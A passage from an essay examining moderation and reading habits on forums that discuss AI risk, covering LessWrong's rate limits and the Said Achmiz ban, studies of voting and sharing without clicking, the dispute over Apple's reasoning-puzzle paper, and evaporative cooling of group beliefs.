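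The best evidence is in Hacker News' own logs. For every AI story over a year, a researcher would need the time of each vote and flag, an anonymous code for each flagger, and a record of when moderators turned flags off. They could then compare risk stories with launch stories that had the same number of points after half an hour, and check whether the same few accounts kept flagging one side. The site could allow this without naming anyone.

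Without the logs, someone could record the front page and the newest submissions every minute, much as Shirriff did in 2013, and count how often each kind of story suddenly drops. They would have to remove the duplicates by hand, and they still couldn't tell whether a particular story fell because of members' flags, the software or a moderator.

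## How strict should moderators be?

Hacker News moderators mostly decide which stories people see. LessWrong's moderators also decide who gets to write, and they have become much stricter about it since 2023. They cite Yudkowsky's *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), an essay from the site's first year, as background to their approach.

### The case for strictness

Yudkowsky imagines a fool joining a forum full of intelligent discussion and commenting a lot. The forum becomes slightly less fun. Its members stay because they are used to it, but it attracts fewer good new members. When a second fool joins and the two start talking to each other, some of the old members leave, starting with those who have the highest standards and the best alternatives.

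Yudkowsky's second premise is that members could stop this but hesitate until they are certain they have a problem, and by then it is too late. Banning one harmless person seems intolerant, and nobody is sure who should have the power to do it. People who have spent time in universities also tend to see censorship as a serious wrong. Yudkowsky thinks this attitude works for universities because their fees and admissions have already kept most people out.

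He concludes that good forums die mainly from too little moderation. He thinks that people accuse moderators of abusing their power more often than moderators do so, and that anyone who dislikes a moderator can leave. He also urges LessWrong's members to downvote more freely. He bets that when someone wants to downvote a comment but worries that they merely disagree with it, the comment really is bad at least nine times out of ten.

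### How well do the premises hold up?

Bad comments plausibly drive out good members, but LessWrong's decline in the 2010s is poor evidence for this. *The Decline of Discussion*, a post from that period, instead attributes the decline to the site's popular members having less need of a forum. They had met at workshops, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and started businesses or shared houses together, so they could talk in person, on Facebook or on private mailing lists.

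Other members left because of downvotes, which Yudkowsky wanted members to use more. In the 2014 thread *Downvote stalkers*, someone reported that several people at meetings had said they used to post a lot, until one post brought them a wave of downvotes. After that, they commented only on a particular blog.

In *Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, a LessWrong moderator explained that their only instruction was to fight spam, and asked the community how to handle mass downvoters. The site banned one in July 2014. But people seem to hesitate less when they can act anonymously. Hacker News members flag stories so readily that moderators often have to reverse the flags, whereas a moderator who bans someone has to defend the decision in public.

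The third premise, that too little moderation is the main reason forums die, is the weakest. Yudkowsky relied on his memories of forums he had watched decay, often as the person running the server. In *Discourse Norms*, a member who rejected his advice remembered other forums that had died because people downvoted their opponents and moderators helped their friends. Neither counted cases. A moderator's memory is also likely to be skewed, because moderators see every bad comment but not the essays people were too nervous to post.

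Even if Yudkowsky would win his bet, downvoting freely could do a lot of damage. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments, and only 20 of them are good comments that challenge the majority. Members downvote 100 comments, and 90 of those deserve it. If the other ten are all among the 20, members have downvoted half of the forum's good dissent, even though 90% of their downvotes were deserved.

### A higher bar for newcomers

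In early 2023 many people joined LessWrong to talk about AI, and more came that spring after Yudkowsky wrote about its dangers in *TIME*. The team responded with *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), which said that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them and that members would need some karma, probably between 1 and 10 points, to vote. One moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay and warned that fiction and long manifestos were likely to be rejected.

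Posts about AI faced a higher bar than most because there were so many of them. If a newcomer's post fell short, the moderator recommended about 16 hours of background reading and four hours of thinking before trying again. People who wanted to argue that AI risk was a silly concern had to engage with the existing arguments, because the site had already received many such posts. The moderator also thought a recent batch of posts claiming that alignment was doomed tended to be poorly argued, though he didn't strongly disagree with them.

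Twenty hours of reading is a fair requirement for someone who wants to do AI safety research, but it is a lot to ask of a biologist who has noticed one mistake about bioweapons tests. A reading requirement also filters by opinion, even if unintentionally, because people who find the first few hours unconvincing have little reason to continue. The team said it tried hard not to reject posts for disagreeing with it, and planned to display rejected submissions so anyone could check.

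### Automatic rate limits

Later in 2023 the moderator Raymond Arnold announced a system that restricts members without anyone deciding to. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* sets out its four inputs. They are a member's total karma, the karma from their last 20 posts and comments, the part of that which comes from the past month, and the number of different people who downvoted their recent writing. The last one is there so that a single angry person can't silence anybody. These were the main limits on comments in January 2025:

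| Member's record | Limit on comments |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or less | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, and total below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or less, from 3 or more downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or less, from 4 or more downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or less, from 4 or more downvoters, and total of 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
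| Past month's karma of −30 or less, from 5 or more downvoters, and total of −1 or less | 1 a week |

Similar rules cover posts. New members can publish two a week, and the harshest limit is one every four weeks.

Suppose a sceptic about AI risk has 300 karma in total. Nineteen of her last 20 comments have earned 12 points between them. The latest, an attack on a popular argument, stands at −18 after four people downvoted it. Her recent karma, the total for those 20 comments, is −6, so she can write one comment a day. If nobody votes on her next few comments, her recent karma falls further, because each new comment pushes an older, liked one out of the last 20. Once she has lost nine of her 12 points this way, her recent karma is −15, and she can comment only once every three days.

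Arnold's reasons were practical. The team was spending about 20 minutes a day on new and downvoted members, and he found it emotionally exhausting to keep working out where to draw the line. One member replied that he doubted there was a problem, since he hadn't noticed the site being full of prolific but mediocre writers.

### Who gets caught?

Several members complained that the limits had been applied to them unfairly. One warned that a strong downvote from the person you are arguing with could be enough to trigger a limit. Arnold agreed that the safeguard against this was weak. Anyone who comments a lot collects a few downvoters, even if most readers like what they write, so a single strong downvote can trigger a limit. He thought the system probably shouldn't have limited the member who complained. Another member had waited seven days to post his complaint and was thinking of leaving.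 A moderator replied that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed quite bad.

The rules also encourage bland comments. Since old downvotes stop counting after 20 more comments, the complaining member advised people to use up their daily allowance on remarks nobody would bother to vote on. He also advised against stating a fact that most readers don't know, because they tend to downvote it instead of asking for evidence.

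For a forum that discusses AI risk, the most serious complaint is that people run into the limits for disagreeing with the site's views. Arnold said this does happen, but that most people who complain of it have written something poorly argued or repeated an old argument without answering the standard replies. He pointed out that two of the site's most popular posts ever were critiques of its prevailing opinions. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano wrote those posts, but both were already well known, so the posts' success is weak evidence of how an unknown critic would do.

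By Arnold's own account, weak comments usually get a few upvotes if they agree with the consensus and a few downvotes if they disagree. A newcomer who shares the majority's view of AI can therefore write mediocre comments until he improves, while a sceptic whose comments are no better is soon limited to one a day. Arnold believed that strong dissent does very well, but few people write strong comments in their first week. One moderator thought that very few members were under a limit at any time. The team hasn't published how many of the limited members were critics of the site's views.

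### The ban on Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz had used LessWrong since its early days and built GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading it. He was best known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, and for telling them when their answer didn't satisfy him. On August 22, 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned him for three years.

The moderators had first warned Achmiz roughly eight years earlier. After he fell out with Duncan Sabien, another prolific member, they wrote in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023) that the two were possibly the most complained-about users since the site's relaunch. The moderators limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.

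Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, describes a pattern in which Achmiz asks a short question that seems to imply a post's author has been careless, the author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it as confused or insufficient. If the author objects to being judged, Achmiz says he is only discussing the substance. Eventually the author gives up, feels that a lot of people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

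Habryka guesses that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as an acceptable reply. At that rate, a critic who spends an hour writing comments gives authors five hours of work. Habryka argues that ignoring the critic doesn't help, because readers take silence to mean that the author has no answer. Achmiz himself wrote in 2020 that an author who ignores a simple request for clarification should be "interpreted as ignorant".

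The votes may have added to the pressure. Habryka suspected that a few replies into these threads, almost all the remaining voters were moderators and a handful of very active members with powerful votes, some of whom took a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. An author could easily mistake their votes for the opinion of the whole site. But Habryka hadn't looked at the voting records and wasn't confident this was happening.

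Habryka justified the length of the ban with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence gains someone *g* and the chance of catching them is *p*, the punishment has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter them. An offence that moderators catch one time in ten therefore needs a punishment more than ten times the gain. He thinks veiled aggression is hard to catch because its author can always deny it. But innocent people deny it too, and the formula doesn't account for them. Habryka accepted this when a member raised it.

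Habryka credited Achmiz with helping to stop LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, where people praise each other and avoid saying anything critical. But he was more afraid of a culture of sneering, in which people tear ideas down without helping anyone find better ones.

### The replies

In the first paragraph of the announcement, Habryka wrote of spending around a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to understand how to be a good commenter. Achmiz objected that there was nothing he had failed to understand, and that he and the moderators simply disagreed about how a forum should work.

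Twenty minutes a day is about 120 hours a year, so one man was taking up nearly as much of Habryka's time as the team had been spending on all new and downvoted members. That is a real burden, but the moderators created part of it by choosing to keep arguing with him.

The fullest reply came nine months later from Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz and a frequent author on the site. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis (2026) argues that a forum can only force people to get their arguments right if its members point out everything that is wrong, including minor errors. He noticed that the authors' complaints, as Habryka summarised them, were about the critics' tone and relevance, not their accuracy.

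Davis also thinks the difference in effort is irrelevant, because checking a claim is usually easier than making one. An honest author gains from a question that exposes a flaw, and readers can downvote a foolish question. He adds that an author's silence is some evidence that they can't answer, and that no rule can change this.

Davis then checked which authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka had earlier named several discouraged authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, and claimed that there were dozens of others. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him, though he later added that he trusted Habryka's account of an old conversation. Jacob Falkovich, also on the list, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". Davis found several authors who disliked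 Achmiz's comments, but only one, Sabien, who had unambiguously kept work off the site because of him.

Habryka says the complaints weren't the basis of his decision and that he would have made it without them. Davis replies that if Achmiz's comments were as harmful as Habryka believes, prominent authors should have complained, so doubts about the complaints count against that belief. Davis is right, although authors who quietly gave up may never have complained.

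LessWrong already had milder tools, announced in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018), that let established authors ban people from commenting on their posts. Eight members had used them against Achmiz, and Davis thinks this should have been enough. Habryka answers that Achmiz kept criticising authors elsewhere on the site for using the tools. Davis read those comments and considered them all reasonable, since Achmiz was mostly discussing the feature or answering people who had written about him.

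Habryka and Davis also disagree about how much a banned user loses. Habryka feels comfortable governing with few checks on his power because people can go elsewhere, as Yudkowsky recommended. Davis points out that the site was relaunched in 2017 to create a single place where everyone in the community would read and answer each other. Anyone can publish an objection to an argument about AI risk on a blog, but fewer of the people who believe the argument will see it there.

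### What exactly is in dispute?

Both sides accept that Achmiz found real errors and that some authors dreaded him. They disagree about whether the harm a demanding critic does to a forum, in posts people don't write and hours they lose, outweighs the benefit of exposing errors. Neither Habryka nor Davis has the numbers needed to settle this, which are how many good posts Achmiz prevented, how many errors he caught that others would have missed, and how many readers those errors would have misled.

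The ban on Achmiz makes it possible to estimate some effects of strict moderation. A researcher could compare authors whom Achmiz often questioned with similar authors whom he left alone, and see whether the first group has posted more since August 2025. Experts who don't know the posts' dates could also look for uncorrected errors in posts from before and after the ban. So far there are only conflicting impressions. One member who had been afraid of Achmiz said they were now more likely to try posting again, while another said the site had become less useful for getting criticism.

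Discussions of AI risk probably need such critics more than most discussions do. Many of the arguments are abstract and concern systems that don't exist yet, so "can you give an example?" is often the best question to ask, and an author may have no good answer. Persistence also matters. In the invented thread about the safety report, the blogger never corrected his summary. If the biologist had asked him about page 94 four times, he could have described her much as Habryka describes Achmiz.

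### An experiment with posted rules

There is better evidence about a gentler kind of strictness, posting the rules. Matias (2019), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, reports an experiment he ran with r/science, a subreddit that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Of 2,190 discussions in August and September 2016, a random selection carried a notice at the top. The notice, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, welcomed readers, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators.

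Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, which Matias measured by whether moderators left the comment up. According to his paper's abstract, the notice raised that chance by more than 8 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average. It changed both how people behaved and who chose to join.

For every 100 newcomers who would have commented without the notice, about 170 commented with it. The discussions improved as acceptable comments roughly doubled, from about 53 to 103. Unacceptable comments also rose, from about 47 to 67, because so many more people took part, so the moderators had more to remove.

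These results support part of Yudkowsky's first premise, since people seem more willing to join a discussion when they expect someone to keep order. They fit less well with his picture of invading fools. Nearly half of first-time commenters broke the rules, but a short notice made newcomers more likely to follow them. Many of the rule-breakers therefore probably meant well but didn't know what the forum wanted. Arnold similarly describes some of LessWrong's newcomers as rude, but others as hard to read or unaware that they are repeating an earlier discussion.

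Well-meaning regulars can also lower the quality of a forum, and they are harder to deal with. In 2023 Arnold described members whose comments rate 2.5 or 2.9 on a scale where moderators step in at 3. No single comment seems worth a warning, but hundreds of them together make the forum worse. A notice is unlikely to help with such members if they have known the rules for ten years.

Reminders don't work everywhere either. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated news feed and tested seven messages, including reminders of how others behave and how people should behave. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The r/science notice may have worked better because it listed specific things that real moderators would remove. Matias didn't measure whether the remaining comments were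 true. A rule against jokes is also much easier to apply fairly than a rule against bad arguments about AI.

### Which kinds of strictness have support?

The evidence is strongest for short, specific rules that people see before they comment and that moderators then enforce. Banning people for spam or for abusing votes also makes sense, because moderators can check the records and the bans don't remove arguments from the discussion.

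Reviewing first posts is reasonable, given how many newcomers on r/science broke the rules, though nobody has tested LessWrong's review process. Moderators would lose less outside expertise if they judged a post more by whether it gives reasons readers can check and less by whether its author has read the site's literature.

For tireless critics, a limit on comments per post looks better than a ban. In 2023 notes that Habryka reprinted, Arnold described most of Achmiz's comments as reasonable and his first couple in a thread as worthwhile. The harm came from the long exchanges that followed. The cap of three comments per post left room for the useful ones and prevented most of the rest, and by Habryka's account Achmiz behaved better for a few months after it was imposed. A permanent cap would have been a fairer next step than a three-year ban.

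Automatic limits based on karma are the hardest to justify, because they turn a majority's dislike into a restriction on speech. Arnold has suggested asking downvoters separately whether the person should comment less, and counting only those answers towards the limit. Some voters would still say yes to anyone who annoyed them, but a reader who only thought a sceptic was wrong about AI could downvote her without helping to silence her.

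## Do people read the article before arguing about it?

A member of Hacker News or Reddit can vote on an article, or argue about it, without opening it. People who complain that nobody reads the article usually conflate three acts: voting on a link without opening it, sharing a link without opening it, and commenting without having read the article. Researchers have measured the first on Reddit and the second on Facebook. The evidence about commenters is weaker, even though the complaint is usually about them.

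### Voting without looking

For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger persuaded 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that recorded their every click, page load and vote on the site while they were signed in, from August 2015 to July 2016. For each vote on a post, the researchers checked whether the user had first opened the post's content or its comments.

The participants voted on 41,540 posts, 30,421 of them (73%) without opening the post first. A few heavy users could have produced much of that total, so it helps to look at individuals too. Of the participants who voted, 31% looked first less than a fifth of the time, and only 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were about as likely to look first as infrequent ones.

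A click is only a rough sign of reading. Someone can open a safety report, see that it has 180 pages and close the tab, and the log will still show a click. Opening the comments also counted as looking, so the share of posts that people rated without opening the article could be higher than 73%. But someone who read the article on a newspaper's own site and then upvoted it on Reddit would appear not to have looked.

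Glenski and Weninger (2017) didn't use a random sample for *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit*. They recruited participants through subreddit posts and links from other surveys, and among students at the University of Notre Dame. All the participants knew their activity was being logged, which may have made some of them more careful. Much of what they looked at also wasn't articles. Buttons that enlarge an image got 21% of their clicks, about as many as post titles did, and it hardly matters if someone upvotes an image without enlarging it.

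We can't assume the 73% figure applies to technical forums. People on r/MachineLearning may open links more often than these volunteers did, though the papers there are also longer and harder than most things on Reddit. If the figure did hold on Hacker News, about 290 of a story's 400 points would come from people who had seen only the title. Stoddard's finding that popular stories tend to be good ones would then partly reflect good headlines. Early votes also sway later voters, so a few people who liked a title could start a story's rise.

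### Sharing without clicking

The Facebook study is far larger. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had forwarded about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Facebook's parent company, Meta, helped supply the data. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the analysis covered only links that Facebook users in the United States had shared more than 100 times.

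Like the Reddit measure, this one is weak because it uses clicks as a sign of reading. Facebook is also less like a technical forum than Reddit is. Its users share links with people they know, and much of the study concerned political news. The closest equivalent to sharing on Hacker News is submitting a link, which only one member needs to do. Others then promote it by voting.

The closer a link's politics were to a user's own, the more often people shared it without clicking, which suggests they were passing on a headline they agreed with. This finding may carry over to technical forums better than the 75% figure. Someone certain that AI is overhyped, or that it will kill everyone, could easily treat a headline about a new paper the same way, although the study didn't test that.

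People sometimes quote a third number, 59%, which Glenski and colleagues take from earlier research on Twitter. It is the share of shortened links that nobody read after they were posted. A link can go unread because it bored everyone who saw it, even if the person who posted it had read the whole article, so the number doesn't measure how many people post articles they haven't read.

### What about commenters?

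Neither study shows how many commenters had read the article. Glenski and colleagues chose not to collect comments, because the text could have identified their participants.

The best-known evidence is a prank described in *Why do people comment on articles without reading them first* (Tait, 2016). On April Fools' Day 2014, the American broadcaster NPR posted a story to Facebook under the headline "Why doesn't anyone read anymore?" Commenters protested that they read all the time, but the link led to a short note saying that NPR suspected some people of commenting on stories they hadn't read. The prank shows that some people do this, but not how many. Those who opened the link had a good reason to keep quiet, so the comments would have made non-readers seem common even if most people had clicked.

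Some commenters admit they haven't read the article. In *About The illusion of thinking*, a forum thread about a paper from Apple, one member began "Shame on me for not having read the paper" and went on to suggest that human brains may work much as language models do. The suggestion is reasonable in a discussion of machine minds, and it doesn't depend on what the paper found. People can make worthwhile comments on an article's general subject without reading it, but they do harm when they make claims about what it says or how good its evidence is without having looked.

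Commenters may read more of an article than voters do, or they may read less. Writing a comment takes more effort than voting, which probably puts off some people who have only glanced at the title. But the first comments in a thread have the best chance of reaching the top, and the quickest way to be first is to react to the title.

### Hacker News' rule about asking

Hacker News asks people in its guidelines not to comment on whether someone read an article. In the example given there, "Did you even read the article? It mentions that" can become "The article mentions that". A nearby rule similarly shortens a ruder comment to "1 + 1 is 2, not 3" by cutting the part that calls the other person's claim idiotic.

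The examples make it fairly clear that the purpose is to keep the correction and drop the accusation that someone didn't read the article. Nobody in the thread can check that accusation, and the person accused may have read the article and missed one line, which is easy to do in a long technical report. If they defend themselves, the thread becomes an argument about them, and other readers learn less than if they had been told where in the article to look.

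Two of the site's other rules limit the harm done by people who read only the title, by making the title more likely to be accurate. Members should submit the original source instead of a report about it, and should keep its title unless it is misleading or clickbait.

A fair objection to the rule is that it protects careless people. A member could post a confident comment on every safety report without opening any of them. Others could politely correct each mistake, but nobody could point out the habit, and newcomers would have no reason to trust that member less. For a single mistake, though, the rule does almost no harm. In the invented thread about the bioweapons test, "page 94 says the filters were on" does more good than asking the well-liked member whether he read the report, and a ruder correction would not have come any sooner.

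### Can the comments be better than the article?

Some people skip the article on purpose. Watson, who has visited Hacker News since 2008, writes in *Opinion vs. Skill on Hacker News* that reading the comments first is typically more valuable, because someone will pick out the main points and add insight. Coding Horror's *Please Read The Comments* argues more broadly that comments are noisy but "reliably produce crowdsourced knowledge in aggregate". Both are impressions from people who enjoy comments, and neither is backed by measurements.

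Relying on other commenters instead of reading the article can still be sensible. Nobody has time to read every paper about AI, and three sentences from a biologist can be more useful than a blogger's whole summary. A forum can divide up the reading, so that a few people study the source and everyone else learns from them. This works only if someone does the reading and the others can tell who did. They can't tell from a confident tone, because people who haven't read the source can sound just as confident.

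### Apple's puzzles

An argument about an Apple paper shows this division of labour both working and failing. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each kind steadily larger.

Two of the puzzles matter most here. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

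The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, they mostly failed from three pairs up, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where they failed, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, even though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity, but cautioned that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

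Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* called it "truly embarrassing" that language models couldn't reliably solve Tower of Hanoi. The Decoder, a news site about AI, said Apple's team considered the models pattern matchers, but the paper's introduction only raises this as a question.

### The joke that answered them

A reply appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote it as a joke and had Anthropic's Claude Opus do most of the writing. The first version listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main claims:

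- The models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room to write the answer.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for failing at the impossible.
- Models did very well on 15 disks when he asked for a short program that prints the moves, although he ran only a few trials.

The first claim spread widely. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quoted a version from a widely shared thread: "Token limits, not logic, froze the models" (a token is a small chunk of text). Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, reported on the trade site RCR Wireless that Anthropic had answered Apple, and later added a correction explaining who C. Opus was. The corrected article still describes the impossible puzzle as getting six people across a river in a three-person boat, but that puzzle, with three pairs,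 has a solution. The impossible cases begin at twelve people, which readers could have worked out from Apple's paper.

On Hacker News, a member called gjm11 did check the paper. The claim that the models ran out of room assumed that they had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up the limit at about six or seven disks in Tower of Hanoi. gjm11 found no such requirement in Apple's experiment. gjm11 also noticed that River Crossing becomes impossible at six pairs, but the models were already failing at three, so Apple's mistake of including impossible puzzles couldn't explain the result.

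gjm11 was actually commenting on a third article, which attacked Lawsen's reply, and found errors in that too. Its author had accused the reply of confusing the length of a solution with its difficulty, when the reply explicitly separates them. gjm11 even tried the three-pair puzzle by hand, made a mistake and lost patience. A reader could learn more from that one comment than from the article above it, just as Watson would predict.

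Lawsen then revised the reply and credited the commenters who had noticed the false assumption. Many of them had blamed Claude for the errors, but he explained that this one came from a person who had reviewed a draft. He corrected his estimate to ten tokens a move, which means the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000 available. He now argued that the models were choosing to stop early because the lists were long. Later figures from Shojaee and colleagues count against this as a full explanation, because stopping early can't explain a wrong move, and the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255.

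Apple's paper changed as well. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication from July, confirmed that the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In a November revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They described the River Crossing cases as "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", which understates the problem.

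### How far did the corrections travel?

Lawsen soon published an essay explaining that the reply was a joke, and The Decoder reported that he considered it full of errors, but many people missed this. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complained that people were still sharing the reply as if it were real. Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models and had his own reasons for wanting it discredited, but he was right that it was still circulating. In November 2025, five months later, a machine learning journal club in Austin discussed it as research from Anthropic. The club's write-up, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shin, 2025), which shares its title with Apple's paper, carries a correction from six days later, after someone at Anthropic told Shin about the joke.

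The journal club's members had read Apple's paper closely enough to criticise error bars in the appendix, so lack of reading can't explain their failure. They hadn't checked who wrote the reply, and its content gave them little reason to be suspicious. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as having heard from a researcher who regularly has to review conference submissions of about the reply's quality.

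Careful reading still left a real disagreement about what the experiment measured, while people who knew only the headlines could argue only about whether AI thinks. Lawrence Chan, who worked at the AI evaluation group METR, argued on LessWrong that a model that writes a program for the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing 32,767 moves, shows a working understanding of it. He also asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools it normally has. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the standard solutions are probably in the models' training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. The models in this dispute are now long out of date.

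### Can a site make people read first?

In 2020 Twitter began testing a prompt that appeared when someone was about to share an article they hadn't opened on Twitter. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share them. However, Twitter was evaluating its own product, and people who open an article don't necessarily read it. Even after a 40% rise, most links could remain unopened. If people had been opening a quarter of the links they shared, as in the Facebook study, the prompt would have raised that to 35%.

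NRKbeta, the technology site of Norway's public broadcaster, went further in 2017 and made readers of some articles pass a short multiple-choice quiz before they could comment. Its editors hoped the quiz would check that people had read the article and give them time to calm down. A quiz is harder to get past than a prompt, since someone guessing at three questions with three options each has a 1 in 27 chance of passing. But it could also turn away an expert who has little time, and the thread might be calmer only because fewer people comment. To find out whether a quiz improves the discussion, a site would have to add it to randomly chosen articles and compare the errors in their comments with those on the other articles.

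Other suggestions are still only ideas. Sundar has proposed making people confirm that they have read the full article before they share it. This would slow them down, but they could easily lie. *Because Reading is Fundamental*, a short post on Coding Horror's discussion forum, considers checking how much of the article someone has read and also how many of the other comments, because people often repeat earlier comments. On a busy thread about AI, that might prevent as much clutter as a quiz.

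All of these checks apply to the linked page, which may not be the source that matters. The well-liked member in the invented thread could have read the blogger's whole summary, passed a quiz on it and still posted the same comment.

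## Do forums lose the people who disagree?

In the invented thread about the bioweapons test, the biologist stopped posting because people kept ignoring her corrections. After she left, the forum's members knew a little less about bioweapons tests. They were probably also a little less worried about AI on average, although none of them had changed their mind. People who write about online communities call both effects evaporative cooling. The shared name causes confusion, because a remedy for one can make the other worse.

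### Two effects with one name

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes its name from physics. When the fastest atoms escape from a trap, they take more than their share of the energy, so the atoms left behind are colder on average. Yudkowsky used this to explain why some cults seem to become more fanatical after an obvious failure, such as a prophecy that doesn't come true. He suggested that the most sceptical members leave first, so the average view of those who remain is more extreme, even if nobody's belief grows stronger. The usual explanation is that people who have given away their property for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong, so they believe more strongly.

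He had seen something similar on a mailing list about transhumanism, the idea of using technology to improve human beings. A small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians quit the list, most of the others stopped posting, and the remaining group shifted well to the left. On a modern forum, members who stop posting can still vote, so the comments can become one-sided faster than the votes do.

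Yudkowsky gave no figures on who left these groups or what they had believed. One of his cases, a cult that expected a flying saucer, comes from the book *When Prophecy Fails*. By November 2025, LessWrong members were discussing a piece called *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. The idea doesn't depend on that case. One LessWrong member pointed out that Russell Hardin had described the same mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice.

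Xianhang Zhang's *The Evaporative Cooling Effect* (2010) took the term "evaporative cooling" from Yudkowsky but used it for a loss of quality. In Zhang's version, the most valuable contributors notice that a community no longer gives them much, and they leave. This lowers the average quality, so the next-best members are disappointed and leave too. The process continues until the only people left are too unskilled to notice that the group is mediocre.

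The departures can stop partway. Suppose a forum has ten members, whose comments are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, and people leave when their own comments are more than three points better than the average. The best member leaves, and the average falls from 5.5 to 5. The members with scores of 9 and 8 leave next, in that order, which lowers the average to 4. The member with a score of 7 stays, because the gap is exactly three points. If members had tolerated a gap of four points, only the best one would have left.

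Zhang thinks openness is a major cause, because the people with the most to gain from joining an open community are those below its average. One remedy is a gate, such as a fee or a subject too dull to attract casual visitors. Another is special treatment for the best members, which should make them more tolerant of everyone else. Karma systems try to provide this. A third is to divide the community into what Zhang calls warrens, where people see only their own corner, instead of a single plaza where everyone sees everything. Hacker News is mostly a plaza, while Reddit is a collection of separate communities.

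These remedies could easily speed up the cooling that worried Yudkowsky. A gate that keeps out weak comments can also keep out people who reject the forum's assumptions, and a dissenter in one warren can move to another and never argue with the majority again. In 2007 Yudkowsky advised communities to eject people only well after a ban seems justified. If you remove the most extreme critic, he argued, the next most extreme becomes the oddball. He suspected that an articulate troll makes milder critics look reasonable, though he admitted that this theory might not have served him well. If the theory is right, LessWrong's ban on Said Achmiz made other critics there look slightly more extreme.

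### What departures do to an average

In a hypothetical forum of 100 members, 40 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 30 put it at 30%, and 30 put it at 80%. The mean estimate is (40 × 10 + 30 × 30 + 30 × 80) / 100, or 37%. The table shows how the mean shifts when some members leave and nobody changes their mind.

| Who leaves | Members left | Mean | Median | Share who say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
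| Nobody | 100 | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 of those who say 10% | 80 | 43.75% | 30% | 37.5% |
| All 40 of those who say 10% | 60 | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 15 of those who say 80% | 85 | 29.4% | 30% | 17.6% |

The members have learned nothing new when the mean rises from 37% to almost 44%, though an outsider might assume they had learned something alarming. A fall to 29% would be just as uninformative. The median, the view of the member in the middle, doesn't move in either case, so a forum reporting its members' opinion should publish more than the mean.

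Departures alone also can't make any individual member more extreme. If nobody on this forum says more than 80% now, departures won't change that, however many people leave. If members start saying 95%, either some have changed their minds or new people have joined.

If the people who leave are the worst informed, the forum's average view could become more accurate. But even then, those who remain have fewer people to tell them when they are wrong.

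### Did people leave, or change their minds?

Persuasion could produce the same rise. If 14 of the members who say 30% heard a good argument and moved to 80%, the mean would be 44%. So could group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking among themselves. The forum could also attract new members who were already worried. Nineteen newcomers who say 80% would bring the mean to about 44%, even if no one left.

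A survey can separate some of these causes if it asks the same people twice. The change in the average then has three parts:

total change = departures + changed minds + arrivals

The first part is the difference between everyone's average and the average of those who stayed, both taken from the first survey. The second is how much the average of those who stayed changed between the two surveys. The third is the effect of adding the newcomers to the second survey's average.

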